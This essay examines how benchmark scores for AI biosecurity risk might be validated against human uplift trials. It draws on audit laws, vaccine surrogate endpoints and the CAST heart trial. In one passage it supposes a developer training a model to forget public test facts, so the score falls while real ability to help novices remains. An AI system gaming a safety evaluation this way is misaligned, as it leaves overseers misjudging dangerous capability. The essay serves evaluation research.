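Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), company frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, so the pledge was an improvement. But it leaves companies free to decide how much an evaluator sees.

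A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

In September 2026, California also passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Anyone who conducts a covered audit will have to register with the state from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor has since brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. Their reports must state the audit's scope, results and supporting documentation. The laws don't require companies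 to be audited, but an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability.

Illinois requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview of the emerging American rules. Bills in Congress would require independent audits nationally, but none had become law by late November 2026. The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not include a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the companies covered.

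A compliance audit may not examine whether a test is valid. California defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a 100-question virology quiz and to strengthen its safeguards if a model scores above 80. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the quiz, marked it correctly and got a score of 74, without considering whether that score reflects the model's ability to help an attacker.

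An audit would cover validity only if its reviewers knew the subject, could see the questions and had a duty to report whether the evidence supports the company's interpretation of the score. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that fixed a list of approved tests could therefore require auditors to keep checking tests on which models already score near the maximum.

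## How could proxy scores be tied to real outcomes?

To know whether a low quiz score is reassuring, an auditor needs to compare what people achieve with low-scoring and high-scoring models. Researchers have many test scores and a few trial results, but they have hardly begun to connect them.

### Four tiers of evidence

Jasper Götting, writing for SecureBio, ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers. The lowest is theoretical argument, such as reasoning from the obstacles that stopped past bioweapon attempts. Tests of models rank above it, followed by trials in which people do real laboratory work. An actual attack or near-miss involving AI would be the strongest evidence. Götting compares tests of models to the laboratory studies that drug companies run before trying a drug on patients.

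Götting estimates that building a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough trial costs millions. Some benchmarks cost far more than his estimate, and LAB-Bench probably cost more than Active Site's whole trial. Benchmarks are cheaper mostly because a developer can reuse them on every new model, while a trial needs new participants each time. Götting thinks researchers might repeat trials annually, but not for every model release.

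He therefore proposes using trials to find "correlates of uplift", which are scores on cheap tests that track how much models help people. Researchers would start with participants' conversations with the models. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake and another did not, they would check whether a benchmark question about that mistake also distinguishes the two models. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial took a step in this direction by testing newer models on old failures, but no novices worked with the newer models.

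### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Götting borrowed the idea from vaccine research. Finding out whether a vaccine prevents a disease can take thousands of volunteers and a long time, because few of them will be exposed to the virus. Measuring antibodies in their blood is much quicker. Callegaro and Tibaldi (2019) explain in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* that an immune measurement that reliably predicts protection can replace counting infections.

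Such a measurement is a surrogate endpoint, meaning that researchers use it in place of the outcome patients care about and expect it to predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding whether a surrogate is good enough. Callegaro and Tibaldi adapt them to vaccines, and with antibodies as the surrogate they come to this:

1. Vaccinated people catch the disease less often than unvaccinated people.
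2. Vaccinated people have more antibodies.
3. People with more antibodies catch the disease less often.
4. Among people with the same antibody level, vaccination makes no further difference.

If all four hold, the vaccine's whole effect passes through whatever the antibody test measures. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The standard is still a useful warning that a treatment can also act in ways the surrogate doesn't measure.

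A heart trial from the 1980s showed how badly a surrogate measure can mislead. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce certain irregular beats, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppress those beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on patients whose irregular beats had already subsided on one of the drugs. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died during an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final counts as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

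The irregular beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but patients who took the drugs were more likely to die. The beats may have been partly a sign of a damaged heart, or the drugs may have done harm in some other way. In either case, the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome was not enough to show that changing the surrogate would improve the outcome.

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, therefore want evidence that treatments which improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Getting that evidence usually takes many trials. For blood pressure, researchers could draw on 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Many surrogates track outcomes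 much less closely. In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, for 52 per cent of surrogates, treatment effects on the surrogate correlated only weakly (0.7 or less) with effects on survival.

An AI developer could repeat the CAST mistake by training a model to forget the facts in a public test of weapons knowledge. The model's score would fall, but it might still help novices interpret failed experiments as well as before. Götting warns that the gap between scores and abilities may widen as more rules depend on scores.

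### Several models in one trial

Each volunteer in a vaccine trial has their own antibody level, but everyone who uses the same AI model has the same benchmark score. A trial with a thousand people and one model therefore yields only one data point about the link between scores and uplift.

To get more data points, researchers could:

1. choose several models that differ widely in ability, and keep each one unchanged throughout the trial;
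2. randomly assign each participant to one of the models or to the internet alone;
3. run the benchmarks on the same versions, with the tools and safeguards that participants have;
4. calculate each model's uplift over the internet alone;
5. check whether higher-scoring models gave more uplift, then use the pattern to predict the result for a model they had left out of the calculation.

The models need to be in the same trial because results can vary a lot between trials. In a table of published studies, Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon, taken from that model's system card. A later card reports a ratio of 1.5 for the same model on a task with the same description, and 1.7 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. A reader who compared the 1.7 with the earlier 2.1 could conclude that the newer model was less helpful, even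 though it had the higher ratio in the later card.

Two or three models are too few. In this invented trial, each group has 100 novices, and 20 per cent of those with only the internet complete a laboratory procedure:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions answered correctly | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Chess puzzles solved | 25% | 40% | 65% |
| Novices who complete the procedure | 22% | 28% | 40% |

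Newer models tend to be better at most things, so almost any test that isn't saturated would put three successive models in the right order. A high correlation between a test's scores and the novices' success is therefore weak evidence that the test predicts uplift. The correlation is 0.98 for the virology test, but it is 0.999 for chess puzzles.

A test unrelated to success could also rank the models correctly by luck. There are six ways to rank three models, so a random ranking is correct one time in six. With two models it is correct half the time, and with five only one time in 120. The success rates are uncertain too. Even if the rates in the table were the true ones, model A would still finish ahead of model B by chance in about one trial in seven.

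Published results have the same limitation. On a virus-reconstruction task, Vaccaro and colleagues report ratios of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The ratios rise with each release, as scores on many other tests do, so they can't show which test to rely on.

More models would help, especially if some were good at chess but bad at virology. The pair of models described earlier comes close to what researchers need. One was trained on data without documents on hazardous biology, so the two should differ in biological knowledge but have similar general ability. If novices did better with the unfiltered model, general ability would be an unlikely explanation. But those models may be too small to help anyone in a laboratory, and training a leading model twice would be very expensive.

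Even without such a pair, a trial of five models and an internet-only group, with 76 people in each, would need 456 participants, about three times as many as Active Site had. Groups of 76 can still easily be too small to detect modest effects.

A knowledge test may also fail Prentice's fourth criterion, because models can help people in ways that have little to do with knowledge. In RAND's cyber trial, AI mainly helped novices get started, perhaps partly by motivating them. Two models with the same virology score could differ in how well they keep a discouraged beginner going.

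### Evidence for each claim

A proxy score that correlates with uplift would support the claim that higher-scoring models help novices more with certain procedures. System cards often make broader claims. One remedy is argument-based validation, in which anyone who relies on a score states each claim that links it to the decision and finds evidence for that claim. Salaudeen and colleagues' framework takes this approach, asking whether each claim concerns something observable or a construct, and whether the testers measured that thing or something else.

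Take an invented sentence of the kind a system card might contain: "The model outperforms expert virologists at troubleshooting and could therefore meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, so we are adding safeguards." It depends on at least five claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model outscored virologists on this test | Accurate marking, repeated runs, and experts who took the same test under fair conditions |
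| It is better than virologists at troubleshooting | Questions that cover the field, and similar results when nobody lists the possible answers |
| Novices would complete more procedures with its help | Trials in which higher-scoring models gave people more help |
| It could help novices create a biological threat | Evidence about the remaining obstacles, and reasons to think that harmless procedures resemble dangerous ones |
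| The developer should add safeguards | Estimates of the harm from a false alarm and from a missed danger |

Developers can often support the claim about the test score. But the sentence then moves from troubleshooting to biological threats without mentioning whether novices would complete more procedures with the model's help, which a trial could check. A more accurate version would be: "The model outscored virologists on our test. We don't know how much it would help a novice, and we are adding safeguards because we can't rule out that it would."

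Salaudeen and colleagues also recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable before interpreting the results, and asking for stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. By that standard, a sentence suggesting a danger needs less support than one denying it, because a mistaken denial would do more harm.

A test that predicts uplift now may stop predicting it if it doesn't measure the abilities that uplift depends on. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on Lissitz and Samuelsen, two testing researchers who argue that a test can be valid for a practical use even if nobody agrees on the construct behind it. This position is attractive to a developer, who needs a forecast more than a theory. But even chess puzzles would predict uplift for as long as models improved at everything together. If a company then trained a model specifically on biology, the model's chess score might not change, and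 the forecast would miss the danger.

If we know why a test predicts uplift, we have some reason to expect that it will keep doing so for a new kind of model. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for a map of how constructs relate to each other and to observations. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI evaluation still lacks an explicit one.

### Measuring uplift routinely

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift measurements to become as routine as benchmark scores. System cards would report how well people and the model perform, both separately and together. Regulators would review any model whose uplift ratio exceeded a set value, and government institutes would keep a secure register of study plans and results.

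Current practice gives good reason to adopt some such system. Of the nine entries in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of published uplift studies, four gave no sample size and only one had made its data available. The word "uplift" also causes confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support, and because research communities use it for different questions.

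Speed is a harder problem, because large trials take months and companies release models more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores:

*U* ~ *β*₁*BM*₁ + *β*₂*BM*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*BM*ₙ

Here *U* is the uplift ratio, each *BM* is a benchmark score, and each *β* is how much *U* changes when that score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate the *β* values from past trials and use them to forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would then run human trials as spot checks and whenever the forecast passed a threshold.

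This is Götting's idea in mathematical form, and it needs many models for the same reason. With three benchmarks and three models, the formula can usually fit any set of results exactly, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that its forecasts are accurate. Researchers also need to spot-check some low-forecast models, chosen at random, because if they tested only models with high forecasts, they would never discover that a low forecast was wrong.

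A reader commenting on Götting's article pointed out that a trial that finds uplift stays informative for longer than one that finds none, which may be out of date by the next model release. If one model clearly helps novices, its more capable successors presumably do too, so researchers can move on to testing whether the safeguards work.

Simulated participants would be faster and cheaper than real ones, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes from customer-service tasks in a retail benchmark that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users. Simulating a novice at a laboratory bench is probably even harder, since the simulator would also have to reproduce a beginner's physical mistakes.

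Some of the proposed statistical standards are too lenient. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that trials should have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Success rates cannot rise fivefold on any task that more than 20 per cent of people complete without AI. In Active Site's trial, 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so the success rate with AI could have been at most about 1.8 times as high. Smaller effects can also multiply over several stages, as in the earlier example of a five-stage weapon.

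They give better advice on negative results. A developer that wants to claim a model gives no worrying uplift should first state the largest uplift it would tolerate, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Active Site's results for the core tasks, for example, rule out a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a safe task is a good proxy for a dangerous one. Experts would rate both tasks on 18 characteristics, such as complexity and the materials needed, and combine the ratings into a similarity score. Researchers would then test whether uplift on the safe tasks correlates with uplift on the dangerous ones, with a suggested minimum correlation of 0.25.

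A correlation of 0.25 means the proxy accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in uplift on the target. According to *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, medical schemes for validating surrogates require a correlation of at least 0.6 between a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. Elsewhere in their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues require a proxy to account for more than 25 per cent of the variation, which means a correlation above 0.5. They present the details as an example that needs testing, and the stricter figure would be the better starting point.

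The method also requires measuring uplift on the target task. In the worked example, the target is writing a plan to acquire dual-use biological materials. Researchers can study this task on paper, but they could not ask volunteers to carry out the plan. Even a harmless laboratory trial raises ethical concerns, because it teaches people skills and may record which ways of using a model work best. The proposed secure register would limit who could read those records.

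Despite these faults, the main proposal is sound. A yearly trial with several fixed models and a public summary would show more about the value of benchmarks than more separate company studies would. It would be most useful if the organisers published their forecasts before recruiting anyone.

### The outcome nobody may produce

Even if a proxy score correlated perfectly with uplift, it would predict only how well people perform harmless procedures, which are surrogates for making a weapon. Blood pressure became a trusted surrogate because researchers eventually compared it with rates of stroke and death. No ethical trial could count completed biological weapons, so nobody can measure how well success in the laboratory predicts success in an attack.

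Researchers can check whether the same benchmark predicts uplift for several harmless organisms and increasingly difficult tasks. If it does, there is more reason to expect it to predict uplift for a related dangerous organism. But Manyara and colleagues caution that a surrogate valid in one setting may not be valid in another. For example, the evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate came from drug trials and may not apply to renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure without drugs.

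Negative results can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's findings to kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered. If AI hardly helped undergraduates in a trial, someone could make the same mistake by concluding that it wouldn't help a trained biologist.

Real attacks would provide the missing outcome data, as some computer intrusions already do for cyber tests, but they might not show how much AI contributed. Götting expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have succeeded without AI. Suppose such people have a 40 per cent chance of success alone and 50 per cent with a model, and the model never causes anyone to fail. One in five of their successful attacks with the model would then have failed without it, but investigators would struggle to tell which. Götting notes that the investigations of the Japanese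 cult Aum Shinrikyo and of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States took years, even though investigators didn't have to work out whether AI had made the difference.
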